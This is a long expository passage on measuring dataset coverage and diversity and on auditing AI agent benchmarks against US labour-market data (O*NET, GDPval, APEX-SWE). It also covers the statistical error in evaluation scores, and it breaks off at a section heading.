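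Comparing totals can't show that a sample has too few handwritten letters if nobody recorded which letters were handwritten. Teams often use a model to guess a missing attribute. *Segment Anything*, which introduced a collection of 11 million photographs for training models to outline objects, did this to show that the collection was geographically diverse. It used a program to pick out place names in the photos' captions, then looked up the World Bank's income level for each country. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, point out that "Georgia" can be an American state or a country. Confusing the two also puts the photo in the wrong income group.

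Small groups suffer most from such errors. Suppose 1% of the photographs come from some country, and the program recognises 95% of those but also assigns 5% of all other photographs to it. The measured share is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059

so the country looks almost six times as well represented as it is. Labelling a random batch by hand gives estimates of both rates, and with them the team can undo the error: (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01.

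### Finding the missing combinations

An empty cell is easy to see in a table of four cells, but finding one across a dozen attributes takes a systematic search. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) develops such a search. It describes a group by a *pattern*, which fixes some attributes and leaves the rest open, such as "English, any length". A pattern is *uncovered* if the number of matching items is below a threshold the user chooses.

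A dataset with too few short letters must also have too few short English letters, so listing both is redundant. The search therefore looks for *maximal uncovered patterns*, which fall below the threshold but would reach it if the restriction on any one attribute were removed.

An attribute with c values can take any of them or stay open, which makes c + 1 choices, and the number of patterns is the product of these choices over all attributes:

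(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (c_d + 1)

Three yes-or-no attributes give 27 patterns. The 20 yes-or-no attributes of the medical questions discussed earlier would give about 3.5 billion.

Suppose the insurer's team now records whether each letter is typed or handwritten, and sets the threshold at 30.

| Language | Length | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Long | 180 | 20 |
| English | Short | 0 | 0 |
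| Other | Long | 0 | 0 |
| Other | Short | 110 | 90 |

The search begins with the pattern that leaves everything open, which all 400 letters match. Fixing one attribute gives six patterns, and the smallest of them, handwritten letters, has 110 matches. Fixing two gives twelve patterns, four of which fall short:

- short English letters (0)
- long letters in other languages (0)
- handwritten English letters (20)
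- long handwritten letters (20)

Any more specific pattern inside one of these four must also fall short, so the team can skip it. That leaves only three patterns with all three attributes fixed to count, and they all pass. The search took 22 counts instead of 27 and produced a list of four gaps instead of nine overlapping ones.

Searching from the top is quick when the gaps are broad, because finding one removes the need to check the combinations inside it. When most combinations are well filled, counting the most specific ones and adding up the counts is quicker. Asudeh and colleagues also built a hybrid called DeepDiver, which fixes one attribute after another until it hits a gap. It then frees attributes again to find the broadest version of that gap, and discards every pattern more specific or more general than that version before looking for the next gap.

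No method is quick on every dataset because the list of gaps can be enormous. For example, a table with 20 rows and 20 yes-or-no columns, where each row has a single "yes" in a different column, has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 11.

The team can use this list to plan what to collect. One new letter can help fill several gaps at once. Thirty short handwritten letters in English and 30 long handwritten ones in other languages would close all four gaps, whereas filling each gap separately would take 80 letters. Finding the smallest set that fills every gap is computationally hard in general, so Asudeh and colleagues repeatedly pick the combination that fits the most remaining gaps.

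They suggest a threshold of about 30, in line with a survey research rule of 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. With 30 test items and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 14 points either way. A team that wants to report a figure for every group needs a higher threshold, such as the 246 items calculated earlier for a margin of 5 points.

Asudeh and colleagues applied the threshold to training data, using the criminal records of 6,889 people. The news organisation ProPublica had collected these while investigating COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. With a threshold of 10, each individual value of sex, age group, race and marital status passed, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which fixed only two attributes. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both repeat offenders.

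The researchers then trained a simple model to predict reoffending. They kept 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing and added the other 80 to the training data 20 at a time. With none in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of the test women. Its accuracy on the test women rose as the researchers added more, and the gains slowed after about 40 had been added. The model's overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so anyone checking only that figure would have missed the problem. The figure of 40 is rough because there were only 20 test women, so each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

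Some gaps don't matter, such as a lack of data on widowed teenagers, of whom there are few. Someone who knows the subject has to remove such patterns from the list. Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal patterns in a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings, using 13 attributes and a threshold of 50. Most of the patterns had five or six attributes fixed, and gaps at that level are unavoidable. Five evenly split yes-or-no attributes divide 1,000 listings into 32 groups of about 31, so every group would fall below the threshold even in an ideal sample. It makes more sense to start with the broad gaps, those with only one or two attributes fixed, of which there were fewer than 50.

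The search requires knowing only which values are possible in the population, so it is a good check on a coverage sample. In a proportional sample, a group may be small because it is small in the population.

### Measuring the distance to a reference sample

If the insurer's post room can supply a random batch of recent letters, the team can compare its dataset with that batch directly. For a single numerical attribute such as length, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is

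D = max over x of |F_S(x) − F_R(x)|

where F_S(x) is the share of the team's letters with at most x words, and F_R(x) is the same share in the reference sample. If the team's letters have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and the reference letters 100, 200, 300 and 4,000, then D is 0.25, because one letter in four is out of place. It would still be 0.25 if the last reference letter had 401 words.

The earth mover's distance (the Wasserstein distance in its simplest form) also depends on how far out of place the letters are. For two samples of equal size n, sort both by length and average the differences:

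W = (1/n) Σ |s₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₎|

This gives 900 words for the 4,000-word letter and 0.25 words for the 401-word letter. If the program performs poorly on very long letters, W is the more useful measure. With several attributes, W, like density-based sampling, depends on how the team scales each one.

Chance alone also produces some distance between two samples from the same population. With n items in each, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) in one comparison out of 20. For samples of 50 letters this limit is 0.27, so a large mismatch can go unnoticed. For samples of a million it is 0.002, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points counts as statistically significant even though it would hardly affect any score. A significance test can only rule out chance, so whether a mismatch matters has to be judged from the size of the distance.

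*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares many attributes at once. It needs a similarity function k(x, y), for example exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), which is 1 for identical items and drops towards 0 as they move apart. Here x and y are usually *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts or pictures so that similar items get similar numbers. Then

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(s, r)

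The averages run over pairs within the dataset, pairs within the reference sample, and pairs with one item from each. If the average similarity is 0.50 within the dataset, 0.40 within the reference sample and 0.40 between the two, MMD² is 0.10. If both samples came from the same population, MMD² would be close to zero.

To test whether 0.10 is more than chance would produce, the team can pool the two samples, split them at random a thousand times and recalculate the value for each split. The practical meaning of 0.10 is harder to judge because the number has no natural unit and depends on h. If h is very large, all items seem alike, so any two samples do too.

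Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, recommend a method whose result is easier to interpret. This method is the "name that dataset" test with the reference sample as one of the datasets. The team takes equally many items from each source, trains a classifier on some of the items to tell the sources apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sources have the same distribution, the accuracy is roughly normally distributed with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test items.

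With 1,000 test items, an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The accuracy also gives a minimum for the total variation distance (TV), since no classifier can do better than (1 + TV) / 2 on average. If a classifier reliably reaches 60%, at least 20% of the dataset would have to change to match the reference. For the 400 letters, where TV is 0.5, the best possible accuracy is 75%.

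A result near 50% is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be too simple or the test set too small. Logistic regression with separate effects for language and length would do no better than chance on the insurer's letters, since both averages match. It would need a term for the combination of the two. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 41% chance of detecting the difference with 200 test items and a 94% chance with 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets, because the items used for training cannot count towards the result.

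A trivial difference between the two sets of letters can produce high accuracy. For example, if the team and the post room used different scanners, the classifier may learn to tell the scanners apart. The letters that the classifier most confidently assigned to the post room are therefore worth reading. If they are all complaints about one kind of policy, the dataset probably lacks such complaints. If they share only a grey margin, the team can crop it and repeat the test.

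### Comparing benchmarks with usage logs

For chatbots, the obvious reference sample is a log of what people have typed. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared 6,070 questions and requests about climate change from three such logs with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each one by topic, what the user wanted and the form of answer expected.

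Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the logs. Energy and climate policy, which users asked about often, were almost absent from the benchmark. About 60% of the benchmark was fact lookup, roughly 40 points more than in the logs, where users more often wanted advice or help with writing. The benchmark mostly called for short answers or multiple choice, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists.

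The differences in purpose and form might have been due to topic, since questions about the atmosphere may lend themselves to facts and short answers. Comparing one attribute at a time could not rule this out, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison within atmospheric science alone, and the differences remained.

ClimaQA is meant to test graduate-level climate science, so the mismatch is a fault only if someone presents the score as a chatbot's accuracy on the public's questions. The topics in the three logs match closely, so the result is unlikely to depend on one website's users. But Liu and colleagues note that people who allow researchers to share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and that English speakers dominate. All three logs could share such a bias. A model assigned the labels, and it may make different mistakes on textbook questions than on casual ones.

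They also suggest drawing new benchmark questions from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. The topics in these reports had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 with those in the logs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of shares are identical and 0 when they have no topic in common, but it can stay high when a small topic is missing. If users' questions fall into four topics with shares of 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, a benchmark with 43%, 43%, 14% and 0% has a cosine similarity of 0.996 even though it lacks one topic. The IPCC reports devote much less space to public awareness and communication than users' questions do, so a benchmark sampled only from the reports would have the same gap.

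Researchers can also use logs to find attributes that benchmark creators had not thought to record. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that when people ask models to use tools such as search or a calendar, they tend to combine several simple requests into one task. The usual benchmarks neglect such tasks. On a new benchmark that includes them, 57 models did far worse than their results on older tests would suggest.

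At a coarser level, *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) uses surveys and logs to identify six common uses of language models, including summarising, reviewing work and structuring data. It names suitable benchmarks for only four of them. Where no log exists, as for most paid work, researchers can use an official list of occupations and their tasks instead.

### Diversity measures

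A team with no totals and no reference sample can still measure how varied its dataset is. The usual measure for categories is Shannon entropy, which is easier to interpret as exp(entropy), the effective number of equally common categories. In the earlier example with four categories of medical questions, the proportional sample has an entropy of 0.85, or 2.3 effective categories, compared with four for the sample with equal shares.

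Entropy depends on the list of categories. Zhao and colleagues found that one image dataset recorded nine kinds of weather and another only three, although both were described as having diverse weather. The second can never score above three, however varied the weather in its images. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) instead builds the list by extracting concepts that a language model represents internally, then measures how well a benchmark covers each. On data from Chatbot Arena, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts and the refusal of inappropriate requests among the worst. This avoids writing a list by hand, but the concepts reflect the model's training data, which is itself a sample with gaps.

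The volume measure mentioned earlier, *geometric diversity*, works without categories. If the embeddings of the items are the columns of a matrix D, it is

G = √det(DᵀD)

For two embeddings of length 1, G equals the sine of the angle between them, so it is 1 at a right angle, 0.5 at 30 degrees and 0 for duplicates. G is zero for the whole dataset if it contains a single pair of duplicates, however varied the other items are, or if it has more items than each embedding has numbers. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard add that G can be used to compare samples of the same size, but not to measure how much of the population a sample covers.

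The *Vendi Score* is a newer measure that gives an effective number of distinct items. Take the table of similarities between all n items, divide it by n and find its eigenvalues λᵢ. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is n for n items that have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 1.75.

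*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) sets three requirements for such measures: diversity should rise when items move further apart, fall when an item is replaced with a copy of another, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the measures it reviews meets all three. The average distance between items, a very common measure, is higher for 16 points piled up in the four corners of a square (0.91) than for 16 points spread across it (0.71). In another example, the Vendi Score dropped from 1.941 to 1.916 when one of three points moved away from the other two.

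Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that meet the requirements, but these take too long to compute on real datasets. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found one that is practical for embeddings. Picture a mound of volume 1 heaped over each item. The score is the volume of all the mounds together, counting any overlap once. For two items at a distance r it is

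1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

which runs from 1 for duplicates towards 2 for items far apart. The user still has to choose σ, which determines how far apart two items must be to count as different.

Even a diversity measure with no such flaws would not establish coverage, because it compares the items with each other and not with the population. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, which is reasonable when the goal is to explore every possible output, such as all molecules with some property. But a target population usually includes only some of the possible items. Adding recipes, tax questions and strings of random letters to a set of medical questions would make it more diverse by any of these measures, but it would cover no more of what patients ask.

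Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse, and found that the creators explained why they needed diverse data for only 52.9% of them. Some creators treated size as evidence of diversity. One team argued that having "such a large number of images" of crowds made its dataset more diverse, but more pictures from the same stadium would add little diversity. In 48.5% of the papers, the creators evaluated the dataset by how well a model performed, but a model can improve by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Zhao and colleagues want creators to define the kind of diversity they mean before collecting data, and then check for it. They also recommend calculating diversity scores with several embeddings, since the result depends on the embedding.

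Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They used all the training images, only those of one sex, or only those from one of the hospital's two scanners. The table shows two versions of the Vendi Score, one computed from raw pixels and one from a neural network's embeddings. It also shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the embeddings with those of a reference sample, here the test set. The last column is the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random patient with a collapsed lung higher than a random patient without one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

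| Training images | Vendi, pixels | Vendi, embeddings | FID (lower is closer) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.96 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 3.09 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men | 2.75 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner | 2.87 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 2.56 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The images of women are the most diverse set when diversity is measured on pixels, but the images from the Philips scanner are the most diverse when it is measured on embeddings, scoring even higher than the full collection that contains them. Neither diversity score predicts which model will do well. The FID predicts this better, and by that measure the two single-scanner sets are far from the test set. A radiology resident interviewed for the study also named the scanner as the main source of variety, because each manufacturer processes its images differently.

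The full training set resembled the test set partly because both had the same link between scanner and disease. In the training data, collapsed lungs were almost eight times as common in images from the Philips scanner, so a model can raise its AUC by recognising the scanner. The model trained on all images had an AUC of only 0.636 when Sourget and colleagues tested it on Philips images alone. A hospital with other scanners would not have the same link, so a small FID is reassuring only if the reference sample comes from the population where people will use the model.

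Before trusting a diversity score, a team can check that it responds to the differences that matter. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) suggests comparing datasets already known to differ in diversity. A team that cares about dialects could take a collection with ten of them, replace the texts in nine with more texts in the tenth, and recalculate the score. If the score hardly changes, the embedding does not capture dialect, and a high score on the original collection is no evidence that it contains many dialects.

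## Auditing agent benchmarks against the work people do

Developers increasingly test AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on simulated office work. Readers then take the scores as a sign of how much of people's work the agents could do. To check that inference, an auditor needs a description of the work people do. The US government publishes one for paid jobs in the United States.

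### O\*NET as a sampling frame

O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each occupation it lists the tasks workers do, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for accountants, and it rates most tasks for relevance, importance and frequency. Version 30.2 contains 18,797 task statements, of which 17,951 have a valid importance rating, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026). O\*NET and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figures use the same occupation codes, so anyone can look up how many people do each job and what they earn.

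O\*NET is only part of a sampling frame, however. It lists kinds of work, which can serve as the strata for a stratified sample, but not the units within them, such as the journal entries that one accountant prepared last Tuesday. Someone still has to find or write the tasks, usually without knowing their inclusion probabilities. The ratings also leave out how many hours a task takes, so a benchmark's creators can't use them to decide what share of the working week that task should represent.

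The list is also incomplete. Catch-all occupations such as "Designers, All Other" have no task statements. When OpenAI used the database in 2025, 36 occupations, including software developers, had no task ratings.

### How GDPval narrowed its population

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, a model produces a document, spreadsheet or other piece of work, and experts compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the whole US economy and narrowed it down in four steps.

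| Step | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sectors that produce over 5% of GDP | 9 sectors with about 76% of GDP | Construction, transport, farming, hotels and restaurants |
| Keep the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector | 44 occupations | Mainly manual jobs, and digital jobs outside their sector's top five |
| Have professionals write tasks from their own work | 1,320 tasks | Physical work, conversations, and work that needs private data or in-house software |
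| Publish a subset | 220 tasks | 25 of the 30 tasks for each occupation |

In the second step, the team placed each occupation in the sector that employs the most people in it, then had a language model label the occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work. These rules had some odd effects. The benchmark includes concierges, whose total pay is $1.8 billion a year, because they rank among the top five in real estate. It leaves out the sixth-ranked occupation in professional services, even though the fifth earns $109 billion. Registered nurses qualified, but GDPval covers only the part of their job that ends in a computer file.

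People in the 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives an average wage of $69,770, and its figures imply about 156 million jobs, so total US pay is nearly $11 trillion. The benchmark's occupations therefore account for a little over a quarter of US pay, and the third step then excludes much of the work done in them.

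The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Their work may differ from that of a junior employee at a small firm. Other experts in the same occupations rated how representative each task was, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5. These ratings are evidence that the tasks are typical cases, but they don't show that 30 tasks cover the parts of a job in the right proportions.

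GDPval has the same number of tasks for each of its 44 occupations, which makes it a coverage sample of those occupations. General and operations managers, who together earn $477 billion, count the same as concierges, so the plain average over tasks doesn't estimate an average weighted by work or pay. The public set has five tasks per occupation, so each task accounts for 20 percentage points of an occupation's score.

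Patwardhan and colleagues call the dataset "a limited, initial cut of knowledge work tasks". They also say that their prompts give the model all the context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. To measure the effect, they cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, and GPT-5 did worse. The grading is another limitation, since two human experts agreed on 71% of comparisons and the free automated grader agreed with a human on 66%.

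GDPval measures how often professionals rate a model's work at least as highly as a human expert's on fully specified computer tasks, which other experienced professionals in 44 occupations submitted. The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on the public set. That figure is useful, but it is not the share of the US economy that the model could take over.

### Mapping 43 benchmarks to the labour market

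GDPval started from a list of occupations, which most agent benchmarks do not. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET's 23 job families and the occupations within them, and separately to its 41 general work activities, such as getting information, which the paper calls skills. A task could match several entries, and the sample apparently produced 19,179 matches to job families. Two people checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

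The computing and mathematics family has the most matches, with 8,622, or 45% of the total, according to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a news summary of the study. Other fields where people work mostly on computers hardly appear. Management work is 88% digital but has 1.4% of the matches, legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%.

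Wang and colleagues report that computing and mathematics make up 7.6% of US employment, which looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* puts the group at 3.4%, and the Bureau reported the same share for May 2024, the year of the study's data. The 7.6% may be a share of digital work only, since the study also weighted jobs by how digital they are. If 3.4% is right, computing's share of the benchmarks is 13 times its share of jobs, not six times. Management's share of the benchmarks is also uncertain, because the news summary gives a count of 676, which would be 3.5% of the matches. Either way, it is well below management's 7.2% share of jobs.

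These shares describe a sample of 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. To save money, the researchers took about 300 tasks from most of the larger benchmarks, so WebShop, which has 12,251 online shopping tasks, counts about as much as SWE-bench, which has 2,294. This is probably better than counting every task for measuring where benchmark creators put their effort, since thousands of near-identical shopping tasks don't take much more effort to create than a few hundred.

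Labelling errors matter most for the smallest shares, as with the photographs sorted by country. Legal work's 0.3% is only about 58 matches, so a few dozen mistaken matches could account for most of it. Computing's 45% is too large to be the result of labelling errors.

The study also covers only agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues note that many of the neglected fields already have plenty of single-step tests, such as classifying a document. It is therefore fair to conclude that agents are rarely tested on legal work, but not that AI in general is rarely tested on it.

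Among skills, the benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. The average share is only 2.4%, because employment is divided among 41 activities according to how important each one is in each job. Activities with no benchmark tasks are therefore better evidence of imbalance than these small shares. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports that working with computers has 6,840 benchmark tasks, while guiding and motivating subordinates has none.

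### When a field counts as covered

According to Wang and colleagues, the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. They define coverage as

coverage = distinct paths that the tasks match / all paths in the taxonomy

A path runs from the top of the taxonomy down to one of its most detailed entries. For domains, these entries are 5,806 descriptions of tasks that involve a computer.

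The published percentages do not fit this definition. There are 23 job families, and 56.5% is 13/23; there are 41 skills, and 85.4% is 35/41. Every benchmark's domain figure is also a whole number of 23rds. GDPval's is 47.8%, or 11/23. To cover that share of the detailed descriptions, its 220 public tasks would have to match about 2,775 of them, or nearly 13 each. A family appears to count as covered once one task matches anything in it.

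Three of the skill figures are multiples of one-ninth instead, probably because someone counted them against the taxonomy's nine middle-level groups. One of these, TravelPlanner's 44.4%, is the sixth-highest skill coverage of the 43 benchmarks as a result, although TravelPlanner tests only trip planning. The news summary took the 56.5% to be a share of all work activities, and readers of the definition would probably do the same.

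How much a benchmark covers depends heavily on what one counts. GDPval's public tasks can be described in all of these ways:

| What is counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General work activities, by GDPval's own count | 26 of 41 | 63% |
| Job families, by Wang and colleagues' mapping | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Detailed O\*NET tasks, by GDPval's own count | 208 of 1,470 | 14% |
| US occupations with wage data | 44 of 831 | 5% |

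The 1,470 tasks are presumably those of the 44 chosen occupations, since O\*NET has more than 18,000 in total. So even within those occupations, the public set leaves out six of every seven tasks.

A stricter threshold could also require 246 tasks per family, the number needed to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points, as calculated earlier. Legal work, with about 58 matches, and architecture and engineering, with about 134, would then no longer count as covered. Management, with about 269, still would. At most 11 of the 23 families would remain, and only by pooling tasks from benchmarks that have different scoring rules and can't share a single score.

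Adding items to a benchmark doesn't improve its coverage if they all test the same kind of work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) measures coverage within each occupation, and its 114 items for economists cover only two of the ten work activities that O\*NET lists as relevant to them.

The one-task threshold is enough to identify the fields that nobody has tested, of which there are ten. But measuring how well agents do legal work requires enough legal tasks, spread across the different things lawyers do.

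### Whether the mismatch matters

A benchmark made up mostly of programming tasks could still provide some evidence of how well agents do other jobs if the skills transfer. Wang and colleagues accept that agents can use software to do work in many fields, and the news summary calls software engineering "an incubator" for other uses.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether performance on computing tasks transfers to management tasks. The study covered 36 combinations of a model and an agent program, tested on tasks from 35 occupations. The five combinations that scored 12% or less on computing tasks all scored below 11% on management tasks. But among the four that scored between 36% and 40% on computing, management scores ranged from 14% to 39%. Part of that range is chance, because the results come from only 65 tasks across ten occupational groups. Still,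 computing scores would have given a manager little help in choosing among those four. Researchers need to include some management tasks to test whether performance transfers.

Another objection is that the number of jobs is the wrong measure. Weighting by total pay makes the neglect of management look worse, because management accounts for $1,326 billion and computing for $564 billion. Li and colleagues prefer to ask workers. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 people rated their duties by how much they would like to hand them over to AI, and picked occupations where the wish was strong and total pay was high. Reporters most wanted help checking facts against sources. Li and colleagues compare this with a GDPval task that involves producing an edited article from a ready-made packet of sources, though one task out of 30 doesn't show that GDPval neglects fact-checking.

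Weighting by current use gives a very different result. The Decoder reports an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly half of the tool calls agents made through the company's public interface. Benchmarks with 45% of their matches in computing are close to a proportional sample of that population. This is a good defence of a benchmark that claims to measure how well agents do what people now use them for, but it doesn't support claims about work in general, because people mostly give agents jobs that agents can already do.

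The last objection is that O\*NET describes American jobs, largely as people did them before AI agents. A claim about work in Germany or India needs local employment figures and perhaps a local catalogue of occupations. Dorsey and Oppler, in an OECD chapter on comparing AI with human abilities, treat choosing an occupational taxonomy as the first step and sampling occupations from it as the second.

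Outdated descriptions are harder to fix. An accountant who now spends the morning checking an agent's journal entries may be doing a task that O\*NET doesn't list, and a benchmark built from the list will leave it out. Other studies won't necessarily reveal the omission, because O\*NET's *AI Impact Review* found that much large-scale research on AI and jobs relies on the same catalogue. To find such tasks, researchers would have to record what a sample of workers do in a day.

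### Work that the score does not check

A task drawn from the right population can still produce a misleading score if the scoring covers only part of the work. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose that benchmark creators fill in a one-page record with four fields. In their main example, a task from the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, an agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service.

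| Field | What it records | The upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | The file, login details and a local copy of the storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and an uploaded copy of the user records |
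| Evaluated result | What the score checks | Six tests that the script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place |

For the first field, Hua and colleagues grouped O\*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, inspection and teaching. An auditor then compares the last two fields. If the score doesn't reflect something that the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims require, Hua and colleagues call the omission an *evaluation gap*, and the creators should add a check or claim less. If the requirement comes only from the auditor's knowledge of how such work is usually done, the omission is a *scope boundary*, and the score remains valid for what the benchmark claims.

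One public GDPval task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving federal grants to applicants. In a real office, someone would have to approve the tool and file a record of the approval. This is a scope boundary because it is in neither the task nor GDPval's claims. The task does require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide doesn't cover this requirement, which is an evaluation gap. Experts who compare whole documents might notice that a tool fails for some applicants, but a grader who follows only the guide would not.

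In the upload task, none of the six tests compares the uploaded records with the original file. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. A single added check rejected all three and accepted the correct script.

Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 of APEX-SWE's public "integration" tasks, which require agents to connect cloud and business software. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main output that the source data determined; in ten they checked some of it, and in three none. An agent could therefore deliver altered data in 13 of the 25 tasks and still pass. Hua and colleagues confirmed this by running faulty scripts in two of the tasks and inferred it from the test code in the rest. In one of the two, a script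 uploaded an empty table without ever opening the ticketing system it was supposed to archive, and it passed all 14 tests.

The classification seems fairly solid. Two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks, and a third agreed with the settled version on all 25, although by then the team had refined its definitions on those same tasks. The audit doesn't show how often real agents deliver wrong data. If an agent passed 20 of the tasks, including ten of the 13 with incomplete tests, and delivered wrong data in two of those ten, it would score 80% but would have done only 72% of the tasks correctly.

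Dropping the 13 tasks that aren't fully checked would make the score more trustworthy but the sample less representative. Eleven of them produce collections of records, while ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, so the benchmark would lose nearly all its tasks that produce collections. Adding the missing checks would avoid this loss.

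## How far a score can be from the population's true value

Suppose an agent completes 72% of the tasks in a benchmark, and the scoring is sound. It might still complete 65% or 80% of the tasks in the whole target population, because of chance or selection. *Chance error* arises because a random sample can be slightly easier or harder than the population. *Selection error* arises when the agent does better or worse on the kinds of task that were more likely to enter the benchmark. Standard formulas give the likely size of chance error. It shrinks as the benchmark grows, but selection error may not shrink at all, and nobody can measure selection error from the benchmark's results alone.

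### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The size of the chance error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is the share of correct answers on exactly the items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is the share expected over the whole population of items that the benchmark stands for. The average score estimates both, but its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is different for each.

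Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because language models often answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let xᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. Call the variance of xᵢ from question to question *between*, and the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is the variance from one attempt to the next, *within*. If the evaluator asks n questions K times each, the standard errors are

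benchmark accuracy: √( within / (n × K) )

generalized accuracy: √( (between + within / K) / n )

The formula for generalized accuracy comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In one of Miller's examples the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that *between* is 1/12 and *within* is 1/6. For a benchmark of 198 questions, this gives the following standard errors in percentage points:

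| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Repeating the questions can shrink the standard error for benchmark accuracy as far as the budget allows. But the standard error for generalized accuracy stays above 2 points, because asking the same 198 questions again provides no information about the questions left out.

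Miller advises against removing the variation between attempts by making the model always give its most likely answer. On true-or-false questions, doing so would change every xᵢ above one half to 1 and every other xᵢ to 0. That would triple *between* to 1/4 and raise the standard error for generalized accuracy back to 3.6 points.

Suppose model A scores 54% and model B scores 50% on the 198 questions, with ten attempts at each. The margin of error on the difference in benchmark accuracy is 2.5 points, so A is better on these questions. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator must also allow for the questions that the benchmark could have contained instead. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, which narrows the margin of error on the difference because a harder set of questions lowers both scores. But even if the two models' xᵢ have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 4.8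 points, so A's 4-point lead could be due to which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. The example contains an arithmetic error. Under its assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 questions are enough. Both numbers are far above the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a popular graduate-level science benchmark.

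### What NIST found with 22 models

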